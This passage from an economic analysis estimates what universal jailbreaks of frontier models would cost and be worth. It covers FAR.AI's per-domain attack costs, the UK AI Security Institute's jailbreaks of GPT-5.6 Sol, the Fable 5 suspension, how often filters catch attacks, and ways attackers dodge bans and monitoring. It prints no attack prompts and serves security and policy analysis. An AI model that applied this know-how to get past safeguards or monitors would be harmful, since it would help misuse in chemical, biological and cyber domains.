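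The average cost is the amount FAR.AI spent on random attacks divided by the number of jailbreaks those attacks produced. For Grok, it implies a total of about $3,700 for 63 jailbreaks. An attacker needs only one, and some of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries one attack at a time, drops unpromising ones early, tests the rest on about 100 requests and stops at the first success.

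| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | More than $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | More than $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives only $24 for cyberattacks on Grok, which is apparently an average of the first kind. It also describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain, but the full results show that no attack on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology.

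### A search that found nothing

FAR.AI never found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the $14,200 figure comes from a statistical rule and is not a price. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. An attacker drawing from the same set of attacks should then expect to need more than 333 tries. The researchers converted this kind of limit into dollars.

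The limit is $14,200 wherever the search found nothing, including for biology on Grok, so it seems to reflect the size of the test more than the strength of any one model. The true cost could be $15,000 or $15 million, or attacks of this kind might never work.

Other kinds of attack might cost less. FAR.AI left out attacks in which the attacker adapts to the model's responses, and government testers did find jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that persistence usually helped the attacker in tests of 15 closed models. The success rate rose from a few percent with single prompts to nearly 25 percent in longer conversations against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from a few percent to between 11 and 16 percent against Anthropic's models. These are success rates for individual attacks, so they don't show what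 a universal jailbreak would cost, but they suggest that testing with a fixed list of attacks makes a model look safer than it is.

The zeros in biology for Grok and Gemini are also doubtful, because FAR.AI's automated grader missed a third of the successful biology answers in a sample that people checked. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would have scored about 67 percent and failed the test. The grader can't have missed that many every time, since ten of the expert's attacks on the older Grok 4.3 did pass in biology. The results for Anthropic and OpenAI look more reliable, because people who checked 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 found no successes that the grader had missed.

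FAR.AI, which Adam Gleave leads, is not entirely independent of the companies it ranks. It tests models for many developers before release, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. But the security company F5 also ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026).

Measuring the cost of finding a jailbreak in dollars is still unusual. *Compute-Aware Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Language Models* (2026) criticizes the standard tests for reporting how often attacks succeed "but not at what cost". *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models.

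FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as developers released new models, but its launch post still gave the July figures in November 2026. The closest newer measure is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI safety company, which reports the chance that one attempt will break a model's safeguards. For help with chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November, so an attacker would need about four times as many attempts on OpenAI's model. In FAR.AI's test, the cost for chemical weapons was at least 46 times as high for OpenAI's model as for Google's. Google may have caught up somewhat, or the gap may be smaller because Gray Swan counts single successes instead of universal jailbreaks.

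### Labor, tools and banned accounts

FAR.AI's estimates cover only what an attacker would pay to use the model. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and leave out the time people spent building it. The launch post warns that the figures are "not a price anyone would pay on a market".

For the stronger models, labor is probably the larger cost. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Gleave, says that breaking OpenAI's or Anthropic's models takes a determined expert weeks. Four weeks of full-time work at $100 an hour would cost $16,000. If half of such attempts succeeded, a jailbreak would cost $32,000 on average, still less than OpenAI's $50,000 reward.

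Anthropic's public test in February 2025 suggests a much higher cost. Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and found one clearly universal jailbreak, which comes to about $370,000 at the same hourly rate. But they averaged only 11 hours each, and many must have repeated one another's failures. A single expert who learns from each attempt should need far less time, so the lower estimates seem closer to what a serious buyer would pay.

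A real attacker would also lose accounts, because asking for harmful help breaks developers' rules. Bans currently add little to the cost. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave thinks that resellers make it easy to get a new account and that developers should require a minimum deposit. If each account needed a $100 deposit and lasted for 20 attacks, testing 1,000 attacks would cost up to $5,000 in lost deposits. That would be more than the roughly $3,700 FAR.AI spent on 1,000 attacks on Grok.

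### Why a cheap replacement limits the price

Replacement cost, *C* in the formula, can be far below what a jailbreak would earn. Suppose a fraud gang could make $100,000 a year with a Gemini 3.1 Pro jailbreak that lasts six months on average. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that income is worth about $47,600. If the gang can find another jailbreak for $600, it should pay a seller no more than $600 plus the value of the time saved by buying.

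A gang without its own software would be willing to pay more for a jailbreak, at least the first time. If the software took 200 hours to build at $50 an hour, making its own jailbreak would cost the gang about $10,600, including $10,000 for the software. But somebody who already has the software can produce another jailbreak for $600. Once two such sellers compete, the price should fall toward $600. People also post ordinary jailbreaks for free.

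Frequent fixes don't raise the price much either. If Google blocked the gang's jailbreak every month, replacing it 12 times a year would cost about $7,200 in API charges. Hacking Team paid about $6,000 for a single month of a working Flash exploit.

The number of people who use Gemini isn't part of this calculation, because extra subscribers don't make the search more expensive. Popularity might lower the price, because more people would look for jailbreaks and share what they found. It could also raise the price if Google responded by spending more on safeguards.

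For GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, replacement cost still limits the price, but nobody knows what the limit is. FAR.AI's $14,200 is the minimum cost of one kind of search, so it can't serve as the limit. A buyer who believes an expert could find a jailbreak in four weeks might pay up to $16,000, while one who needs it tomorrow might pay much more.

### Switching to another model

A buyer can replace a GPT-5.6 Sol jailbreak with a Gemini jailbreak if Gemini can do the job. FAR.AI argues in its launch post that security therefore depends on the weakest models an attacker can reach. The price, though, depends on the cheapest jailbreak for a model that can do the buyer's task, so a weakly protected model that can't do the task doesn't affect it.

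Suppose a criminal would gain $200,000 from Sol's help with a hacking project and $160,000 from Gemini's. A Gemini jailbreak for cyberattacks costs about $600, which would leave him $159,400, so he should pay at most $40,600 for a Sol jailbreak. If Gemini's help were worth $198,000, his limit would be $2,600. The price of a Sol jailbreak depends heavily on how much better Sol is than its competitors at the task. If Google made Gemini as hard to break as Sol, the limit would rise even if OpenAI changed nothing.

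The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, uses similar reasoning in a draft system for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak gets zero for capability gain, the most important of four scores, if an attacker could do as well with other tools or less protected models. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to help knock a website offline would score low because criminals can already buy that service. The system also scores how easy a jailbreak is to find, which is the other half of replacement cost.

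It is harder to tell whether a cheaper model's answers are good enough. FAR.AI checked whether answers were detailed and relevant but not whether they were correct. According to The Cognitive Revolution, researchers at ETH Zurich found that jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy by up to 92 percent, while later work by Anthropic found almost no loss in newer models. A buyer who can check the answers, such as a programmer testing code, can safely try the cheaper model first, but one who can't has more reason to pay for a model they trust.

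Changing a model's settings can also make it a cheaper substitute. Help Net Security reports that turning on reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before answering, roughly halved the success rate of attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast from 88 percent. FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini with reasoning at its highest setting, so a buyer who doesn't need reasoning might spend even less than the table suggests.

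In biology, FAR.AI found no cheap substitute among the four models. Gleave's explanation is that developers started with biology and that its dangerous questions are easier to separate from harmless ones. If FAR.AI's result is right, a buyer refused by GPT-5.6 Sol could not simply switch to Grok or Gemini, and a biology jailbreak would be worth more than a cyberattack jailbreak to a buyer with the same amount at stake. This may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic offer their highest jailbreak rewards for biology.

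Open-weight models may remove that difference as well. FAR.AI left them off the first version of the leaderboard, but according to The Cognitive Revolution, it has never needed more than a few hours to break one. Gleave expects that misuse would move to open-weight models if all American developers adopted the best existing safeguards. F5 found that open models are catching up with closed ones in capability but not in security.

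Open-weight models therefore limit how long a jailbreak of a closed model can sell for a high price, even if nobody fixes it. Positive Technologies and ITMO expect open models to lag closed ones by 5 to 13 months. If GPT-5.6 Sol's help with hacking is worth $20,000 a month more to a criminal than the best open model's, a jailbreak that worked for that whole period would be worth at most $100,000 to $260,000 to him, and less if open models caught up gradually.

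## How long a jailbreak works after it is found

Even if a jailbreak is cheap to replace, a buyer needs to know how often he will have to replace it. The software exploits RAND studied lasted 6.9 years on average. For jailbreaks, the best dated evidence comes from two cases in the summer of 2026 in which testers found a way past a new model's safeguards and the developer learned of it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

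OpenAI gave a few companies access to GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards* (2026), and released it broadly on July 9. Sol is the model's most capable version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with it, describes three searches for universal jailbreaks.

OpenAI ran one automated search for jailbreaks itself, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. At a dollar an hour, that would have cost more than $700,000. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6 percent it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards working, an attacker using the jailbreak solved 10 percent.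 That figure fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, but OpenAI does not say how long the fix took.

Four private organizations also tested the model, starting on June 3. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch, so no fix can have taken longer than 36 days. Most fixes probably took less time, since the testers can't have found everything on the first day.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the third search. It reported jailbreaks to OpenAI over several rounds, and OpenAI changed its safeguards in response. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours, whereas FAR.AI had found none with its 1,500 prepared attacks. Some of AISI's jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they did not appear to make the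 model less capable.

Unlike a criminal, AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of its rules, and saw immediately how the filters classified each attempt. A few hours is therefore a low estimate of how long the same search would take an outsider.

By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. OpenAI gives no date for any individual fix and does not say whether AISI tested the final versions. AISI's blog lists no post about these tests, which OpenAI's safeguards failed, so the main public account is OpenAI's own.

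AISI expects further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. The fixes probably stopped the inputs it had reported, but its experts still found others in the next round. Someone who bought one of those inputs could have lost the use of it within weeks, while someone who employed the experts would have needed only a few hours of their time to replace it.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the government sent it a letter barring foreign nationals from using the model, including those on its own staff. According to Anthropic's first statement, quoted by Willison (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, 18 days after imposing it, and access returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that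 U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change.

A reported jailbreak led to the suspension. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* also attributes the order to a cybersecurity jailbreak.

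The jailbreak was not universal, and Anthropic says it gave access only to routine defensive work that its filters blocked as a precaution. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models including GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, having lost 18 days of sales because of it. But if its tests are right, the jailbreak would have been worth very little to a criminal, who could have used another model.

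Anthropic trained a new automated filter to recognize the technique. The company says the filter blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Researchers at the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

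The fix took at most 18 days from the order, and it may have been ready sooner because Fable 5's return date also depended on the government. The new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so developers have a reason to leave minor jailbreaks unfixed.

Anthropic wants to respond faster to more severe jailbreaks. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using against power grids, it promises to start deploying temporary defenses as soon as it confirms the problem. It was also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

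The suspension disabled every jailbreak of Fable 5, including any that Anthropic did not know about. If the one that ZeroFox saw on a forum on June 10 worked, people could use it for about two days. It might have started working again on July 1, unless the new filter blocked it.

### Four ways to lose a jailbreak

A jailbreak of a closed model can stop working because the developer fixes it, notices someone using it, closes the user's account or replaces the model.

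Developers fix jailbreaks on their own servers, where the model and its filters run, so users don't have to install anything. In the earlier police example, targets who took a week to update added about $15,000 to the exploit's value. If they took an hour, they would add about $90. A fixed jailbreak is close to the one-hour case, so it has almost no n-day market.

A jailbreak can still work occasionally after a fix that blocks 99 percent of attempts, but serious misuse usually takes many steps. OpenAI estimates that useful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attack needed 50 successful exchanges, the attacker would have to send about 5,000 requests.

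Developers can detect a jailbreak when someone uses it. OpenAI scans conversations with a fast filter that picks out sensitive subjects, then a slower model that decides whether to block the answer. In OpenAI's tests on difficult examples, the two together caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6 percent of the cyberattack cases. Other systems look for patterns across several conversations.

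A good jailbreak has to get past these checks every time it is used. If each message had a 1 percent chance of raising an alarm, 100 messages would have a 63 percent chance of raising at least one. The real risk could be lower, because an input that fools a filter once will often fool it again. An alarm can give the developer an example to build a fix from, so a jailbreak with many users is likely to fail sooner, like a widely used exploit.

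An account ban affects one customer, and the jailbreak may still work from other accounts. The banned customer can buy a new account cheaply from a reseller.

Developers can restrict an account without banning it. OpenAI may monitor an account more closely, apply stricter filters to it or cut off its access to advanced biology and cybersecurity help. It also lets companies that build products on its models attach an identifier to each of their users, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole company. For GPT-6 Astra, the flagship that followed Sol, OpenAI treats accounts it considers higher-risk more cautiously. A jailbreak can therefore fail for one customer while it still works for another, and a buyer who complains to the seller may not be able to tell whether it has stopped working for everyone or only for them.

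A jailbreak that nobody reports or detects can stop working when the developer retires the model. OpenAI opened its bounty for GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, and replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with updated GPT-5.6 models on August 6. If Instant was available from the day the bounty opened, it lasted 105 days. Someone who found a jailbreak on a random day in that period would have had an average of about 52 days to use it, even if OpenAI never noticed.

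That limit applies only to the replaced version in ChatGPT. When GPT-5.6 blocks a request, OpenAI lets the user retry it on a less capable model, so older models can remain available alongside a new flagship. Other GPT-5.5 models, or API access, could also have lasted longer than Instant.

A jailbreak found on one model may also work on the next. OpenAI kept its existing GPT-5.6 safeguards for the August versions, so an input that got past them in July had a reasonable chance of still working in August. In OpenAI's tests without external filters, Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did.

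The move to Astra was a bigger change. In OpenAI's tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. If both models took the same tests, at most about a fifth of the requests that succeeded against Sol also succeeded against Astra. OpenAI's tests may not resemble the jailbreaks that criminals use.

Some filters also have to change with the model. Sol has a type of filter that monitors the model's internal activity while it generates text, and OpenAI trains this filter separately for each model because patterns of activity differ between models. An attack tuned to one model's filter may fail against the next model's, though the new filter may have weaknesses of its own.

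### The measured times

The table lists the intervals that can be calculated from published dates. All are upper limits, and a dash means no published dates are available.

| Jailbreak | Longest it can have taken | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, private testers' findings | 36 days from the start of testing | OpenAI dealt with all of them before launch |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI's findings | – | OpenAI worked to block the reported versions by launch |
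| GPT-5.6 Sol, best result of OpenAI's own search | – | Success on CyberGym fell from 10 percent to zero |
| Fable 5, Amazon's technique | 18 days from the government's order | New filter blocks it in over 99 percent of cases |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, any unreported jailbreak | About 105 days from the opening of the bounty | OpenAI replaced the model in ChatGPT |

These few cases are a very small sample, biased toward jailbreaks that were fixed quickly. Testers reported the jailbreaks of Sol and Fable 5 because they wanted the developers to fix them, and both developers had unusually strong reasons to hurry. OpenAI was preparing a launch, and Anthropic could not sell Fable 5 until the government was satisfied. A criminal who keeps a jailbreak secret and uses it sparingly might have it for much longer.

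To study jailbreaks the way RAND studied software exploits, researchers would need to know when each jailbreak was found and when it stopped working, including jailbreaks that developers never heard about. The criminals who hold those unreported jailbreaks have little reason to share their records.

The figures also don't show that *h*, the yearly rate at which an exploit stops working, is constant. The risk that a jailbreak is discovered may be high in the weeks around a launch, when many people are testing the model, and lower afterwards. If the developer then retires the model on a set date, the jailbreak stops working that day. An average life of two months could mean that nearly all jailbreaks last two months, or that most last a week and a few last a year.

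### Jailbreaks that come back

AISI's repeated success against Sol is the best evidence that a jailbreak can return in altered form. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes similar work by his AISI team, which worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 and also tested Anthropic's filters. The team found attacks, reported them and helped to fix them. He argues that attackers and defenders both improve as they respond to each other.

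OpenAI says that many of its private testers also build on their earlier methods with each new launch. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer that blocks one of these jailbreaks may not have blocked the technique that generated it.

Trim's posts suggest that criminals can also keep jailbreaking models for months. His scanning service was still using a Claude Opus model about three months after he published his methods. Either one of those methods still worked or he had found others. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which, but the difference would not have mattered to his customers.

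A developer can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It can release a safer version, but the old copies will keep working, and so will any jailbreak of them.

The remaining option is to make the model less dangerous before release. In October 2026 AISI reported that makers of open-weight protein models had done this successfully by removing dangerous material from the training data, but that users could undo the effect with further training.

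An old open-weight model does fall behind newer ones, though. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. When the gap is shorter, a jailbreak of a closed model loses its advantage over open models sooner.

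## Pricing a universal jailbreak like a zero-day

A short working life lowers a jailbreak's value even to someone who would earn a lot from it. Suppose a software exploit and a universal jailbreak would each earn their buyer $1 million a year for as long as they work, and both buyers discount future money at 5 percent a year. If the exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, as exploits did in RAND's study, *h* is 0.145 and the exploit is worth $1 million / 0.195, or about $5.1 million. If the developer fixes the jailbreak after 30 days on average, *h* is about 12.2 and the jailbreak is worth about $82,000, roughly 1/63 as much as the exploit.

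The 6.9 years probably overstates how long the exploit lasts, because the flaws that RAND's research group bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years. For jailbreaks, 30 days is a round number within the range of 18 to 52 days that the few dated cases suggest.

| Good | Average life | *h* | Value at $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit, RAND's average | 6.9 years | 0.145 | $5.1 million |
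| Exploit, bought from outsiders | 1.4 years | 0.71 | $1.3 million |
| Jailbreak, if its owner kept it working for a year | 1 year | 1 | $952,000 |
| Jailbreak, until the model's replacement | 52 days | 7.0 | $141,000 |
| Jailbreak, private testers' limit | 36 days | 10.1 | $98,000 |
| Jailbreak, round assumption | 30 days | 12.2 | $82,000 |
| Jailbreak, Amazon's technique | 18 days | 20.3 | $49,000 |

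A bought exploit is worth about 13 times as much as a jailbreak that lasts 36 days, which is much less than 63 times but still a large gap. A jailbreak that its owner kept secret and working for a year would be worth nearly three-quarters as much as the exploit.

### Replacement cost changes the answer most

The next table starts from the $5.1 million exploit and the $82,000 jailbreak and changes one input at a time.

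| Change | Exploit | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.1 million | $82,000 |
| Halve the yearly benefit | $2.6 million | $41,000 |
| Halve the average life | $2.9 million | $41,000 |
| Raise the discount rate to 20 percent | $2.9 million | $81,000 |
| Apply the replacement cost | Little change for an iPhone chain | $600 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) or $32,000 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The discount rate hardly matters for a jailbreak that lasts a month. Replacement cost matters far more, because Timm and colleagues estimated that an attacker could find a Gemini jailbreak for cyberattacks with about $600. That lowers the limit from $82,000 by a factor of more than 130, a bigger change than the difference between a 6.9-year life and a 30-day one. The $32,000 figure for Sol is much less certain because it assumes that an expert needs four weeks per attempt and succeeds half the time.

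An iPhone chain keeps nearly all of its value because a substitute is unlikely to cost much less than the $5 million to $7 million Crowdfense was offering sellers. A Chrome chain might lose more of its value, now that XBOW has built a demonstration for about $40,000 in AI charges.

When a cheap replacement limits the price of a jailbreak, the buyer's earnings hardly matter. They would affect the price of the Gemini jailbreak only if they fell below about $7,300 a year. A seller could not easily create scarcity, since FAR.AI found hundreds of different jailbreaks. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that the jailbreaks an expert assembled were far more likely than the random ones to work in three or more domains, so a buyer who looked for his own might find a better one.

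A buyer who replaced a Sol jailbreak every month, and always started looking for the next one before losing the last, would spend about $384,000 a year, far more than replacing a Gemini jailbreak would cost. He would still have more than $600,000 of his $1 million left. Frequent fixes therefore raise a determined buyer's costs but don't necessarily keep him out. He would probably rather hire people who can find jailbreaks than buy them one at a time.

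### Capable models and popular models

A more capable model can make a jailbreak much more valuable, but having more users does not. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI switched off the safeguards of OpenAI's models and had them attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The models started on a machine connected to the network, without a login for it, and had to recover the credentials of an administrator in the company's research division.

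GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

A jailbreak of Sol would be no use to a criminal who wanted to break into networks like this one, however many subscribers Sol had. If a jailbreak of GPT-6.2 Astra let him take $50,000 from each of 20 such companies a year, he would make $1 million and spend about $3,400 running the model.

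Real companies would often be harder to attack. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Unlike most organizations' networks, Zero Energy's was also small and had no cloud services. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. But AISI thought a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

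### Prompt injection is closer to software

A prompt injection, unlike a jailbreak, can become more valuable as the number of deployments grows. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an attacker who chooses between a single ordinary target and a component that many AI agents share, such as a model. Attacking the shared component costs more and carries a higher risk of getting caught, but the damage grows with every agent that uses it. Above a certain number of agents, a rational attacker prefers the shared component.

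For example, suppose a criminal could make $40,000 from the single target after costs. Attacking the shared component would cost him $200,000, including the expected penalty, and bring in $100 per agent. The shared component would be the more profitable target if more than ($40,000 + $200,000) / $100 = 2,400 agents used it. With 10,000 agents, he would make $800,000. Raising the cost of the attack raises this threshold, so regulators and developers can protect a popular model without reducing its use.

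That argument assumes damage grows in exact proportion to the number of agents, and it counts damage rather than profit. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of AI agents that read a news feed and trade for their owners, shows how much damage and profit can differ. One planted item, which cost less than a cent to generate, made each agent place $16,000 to $17,000 of orders out of the $20,000 it controlled. With 10,000 agents on the same feed, the attacker could cause about $160 million of trading.

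He would receive very little of it. To profit, he would have to trade ahead of the agents, which takes capital and a brokerage account, and the paper estimates his gain at about $10 per agent. The estimate comes from a formula for how far orders move prices, not from real trades. At that rate, he would need 100,000 agents on the feed to make $1 million from one attack. In the valuation formula, *n* is the number of agents, as it would be for a browser exploit, but *b* is $10, not $16,000.

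Agents that share a model also aren't equally vulnerable. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tested prompt injections on NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, two systems that let a model use a web browser. Replacing GPT-5 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the attacks' success rate from about 42 to 69 percent in NanoBrowser, but changed it by less than one percentage point in BrowserUse. Buyers of Android exploits have a similar problem, since phones from different manufacturers aren't equally vulnerable.

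An attacker's reach is roughly a model's install base multiplied by the attack's success rate, so a less popular model can yield more victims if it is easier to attack. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan found that prompt injections succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If those rates held in real use, an attacker would find as many victims among 24,400 deployments of Nemotron as among a million of Argon.

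Prompt injections are also often easy to replace, which keeps their price down no matter how many agents they reach. One that worked reliably on a model as well defended as Argon, in a product with hundreds of millions of users, would be much more like a phone exploit.

### Every use can shorten a jailbreak's life

The goods differ in other ways that affect price. The table compares them.

| | Phone or browser exploit | Universal jailbreak of a closed model | Prompt injection |
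|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Devices of the people the buyer is after | The buyer's own tasks | Deployments that read the hostile text |
| Who applies a fix | The device's owner, by updating | The developer, on its own servers | The developer or the company running the agent |
| Who can see an attack | Usually only the victim | The developer, every time | The victim and often the developer |
| After a failed attempt | The device may crash and alert its owner | The buyer can usually try again | The attacker can often plant more text |
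| Account with the developer | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Cheap replacement | Rare for phones | Common, except for the best-defended models | Common |

A phone maker doesn't normally see an exploit running on a customer's phone, while the filters and user monitoring described in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) can catch a jailbreak each time somebody uses it. For a jailbreak, *h* should therefore rise with *n*:

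**V = n × b / (r + h₀ + k × n)**

Here *h₀* is the rate at which the jailbreak would stop working if its owner never used it, and *k* is the chance that one task leads to a fix. Suppose the jailbreak would last a year if unused, and its owner has 100 tasks a year worth $10,000 each. If the tasks never lead to a fix, the jailbreak is worth $952,000. A 1 percent chance of a fix per task reduces that to $488,000, and a 10 percent chance reduces it to about $90,000.

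With a 10 percent risk per task, he can expect to finish about ten tasks before the developer fixes the jailbreak. The jailbreak can't be worth more than $100,000 to him, even if he has 10,000 tasks waiting. Software exploits have a similar limit, but the risk *k* is usually much smaller because the victim or an investigator has to notice the attack.

Unreliable jailbreaks use up this allowance faster. Kumari notes in *Explained* (Business Standard, November 2026) that models can respond differently to similar inputs, so a prompt that fails once may work when changed or repeated. Repeating a prompt is easy, but the developer may notice any attempt. If a jailbreak works one time in four and each attempt has a 2.5 percent chance of leading to a fix, the risk of a fix is about 10 percent per completed task. A jailbreak that worked every time would be worth about $282,000 to the same owner, three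 times as much as the unreliable one.

Variable results also make a jailbreak harder to test before buying. One that works half the time has a one in eight chance of passing three tests, so a careful buyer would want ten or more. Hacking Team could test an exploit on its own computers without Adobe finding out, but someone testing a jailbreak of a closed model has to send it to the developer, who might notice it. The seller would therefore want fewer tests than the buyer, which is another reason to expect subscriptions or payment for each successful task instead of a single large price.

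Exclusivity is also hard to sell, because each use sends the developer a copy of the jailbreak and other people may assemble the same one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories, and could be found there in about 15 minutes.

Approved accounts might eventually become another cheap substitute for a jailbreak. Anthropic says it expects to block risky security work on Fable 5, such as writing exploits, until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate. Once developers approve some customers for that work, an attacker could steal or rent one of their accounts instead of buying a jailbreak. Such an account might even last longer, because the developer would expect dangerous requests from it.

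### When a jailbreak could be worth millions

The best case for a high price is a government agency that needs a jailbreak for one important task and doesn't care how long it lasts afterwards. Suppose an operation is worth $5 million to the agency and will be ready in a week. A jailbreak with an average life of 30 days has a 79 percent chance of still working then, so the agency could justify paying almost $4 million. There is a precedent in the $900,000 the FBI paid for access to a single iPhone, a price that had nothing to do with the exploit's future use.

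Replacement cost still limits what the agency should pay. At $100 an hour, $4 million would buy 40,000 hours of expert work, about eleven times the hours that participants in Anthropic's public test spent to find one clearly universal jailbreak. AISI's experts often found universal jailbreaks of Sol within hours, although they had inside information about its defenses. Paying $4 million would make sense only if the agency believed the model was much harder to break than these systems, or if it couldn't wait. A hundred experts can't necessarily find in a day what one would find in a month, so an agency with a deadline might reasonably pay far more than the search would cost.

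A high price is also easier to justify for a model far ahead of every substitute. Sol failed on Zero Energy, so a buyer could not have used a Sol jailbreak instead of an Astra one, and the next best choice might have been human hackers. If the hackers would charge $100,000 per network and the agency wanted access to five, a jailbreak of GPT-6.2 Astra could save it about $499,000. Five consecutive runs at the median speed would take a little over three days, well within a 30-day life.

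But each run used about 73 million tokens, and AISI had disabled the safeguards. A real attacker would have had to get all that work past OpenAI's filters. The lead may also be short, since open-weight models have recently caught up within four to seven months and another developer might do so sooner.

A jailbreak of an open-weight model could last much longer, because the developer can't fix downloaded copies. If such a model stays useful for two years on average, a jailbreak that brings in $1 million a year would be worth $1.8 million before considering replacements. But the longer life is worth little to a seller when anyone can get a free version of the model with the refusals removed.

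That would change if a company released a powerful open-weight model whose safeguards resisted experts for months. Its first jailbreak would be hard to replace and impossible to withdraw, and nobody would be monitoring its use. It would be closer to a zero-day than any jailbreak sold so far. It would also keep working after others discovered it, unlike the exploits RAND studied, which eventually stopped working when somebody found the flaw. No current open-weight model seems to fit this description.

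### The Frontier Model Forum's ratings

Developers have begun to rate jailbreaks by severity, and their ratings also put substitutes first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* compares it to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. The Forum is accepting comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

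The framework scores four components from zero to three. Two measure severity, and the other two measure how likely attackers are to find and use the jailbreak.

| Component | Measures | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Severity | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Severity | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
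| Ease of deployment | Likelihood | Needs a skilled person to steer it | A novice can run a mostly automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Likelihood | Takes heavy spending, privileged access or special computing | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating, so a jailbreak that offers nothing new can't get a high rating just because it is easy to find. A jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, but developers should handle it through their ordinary policies.

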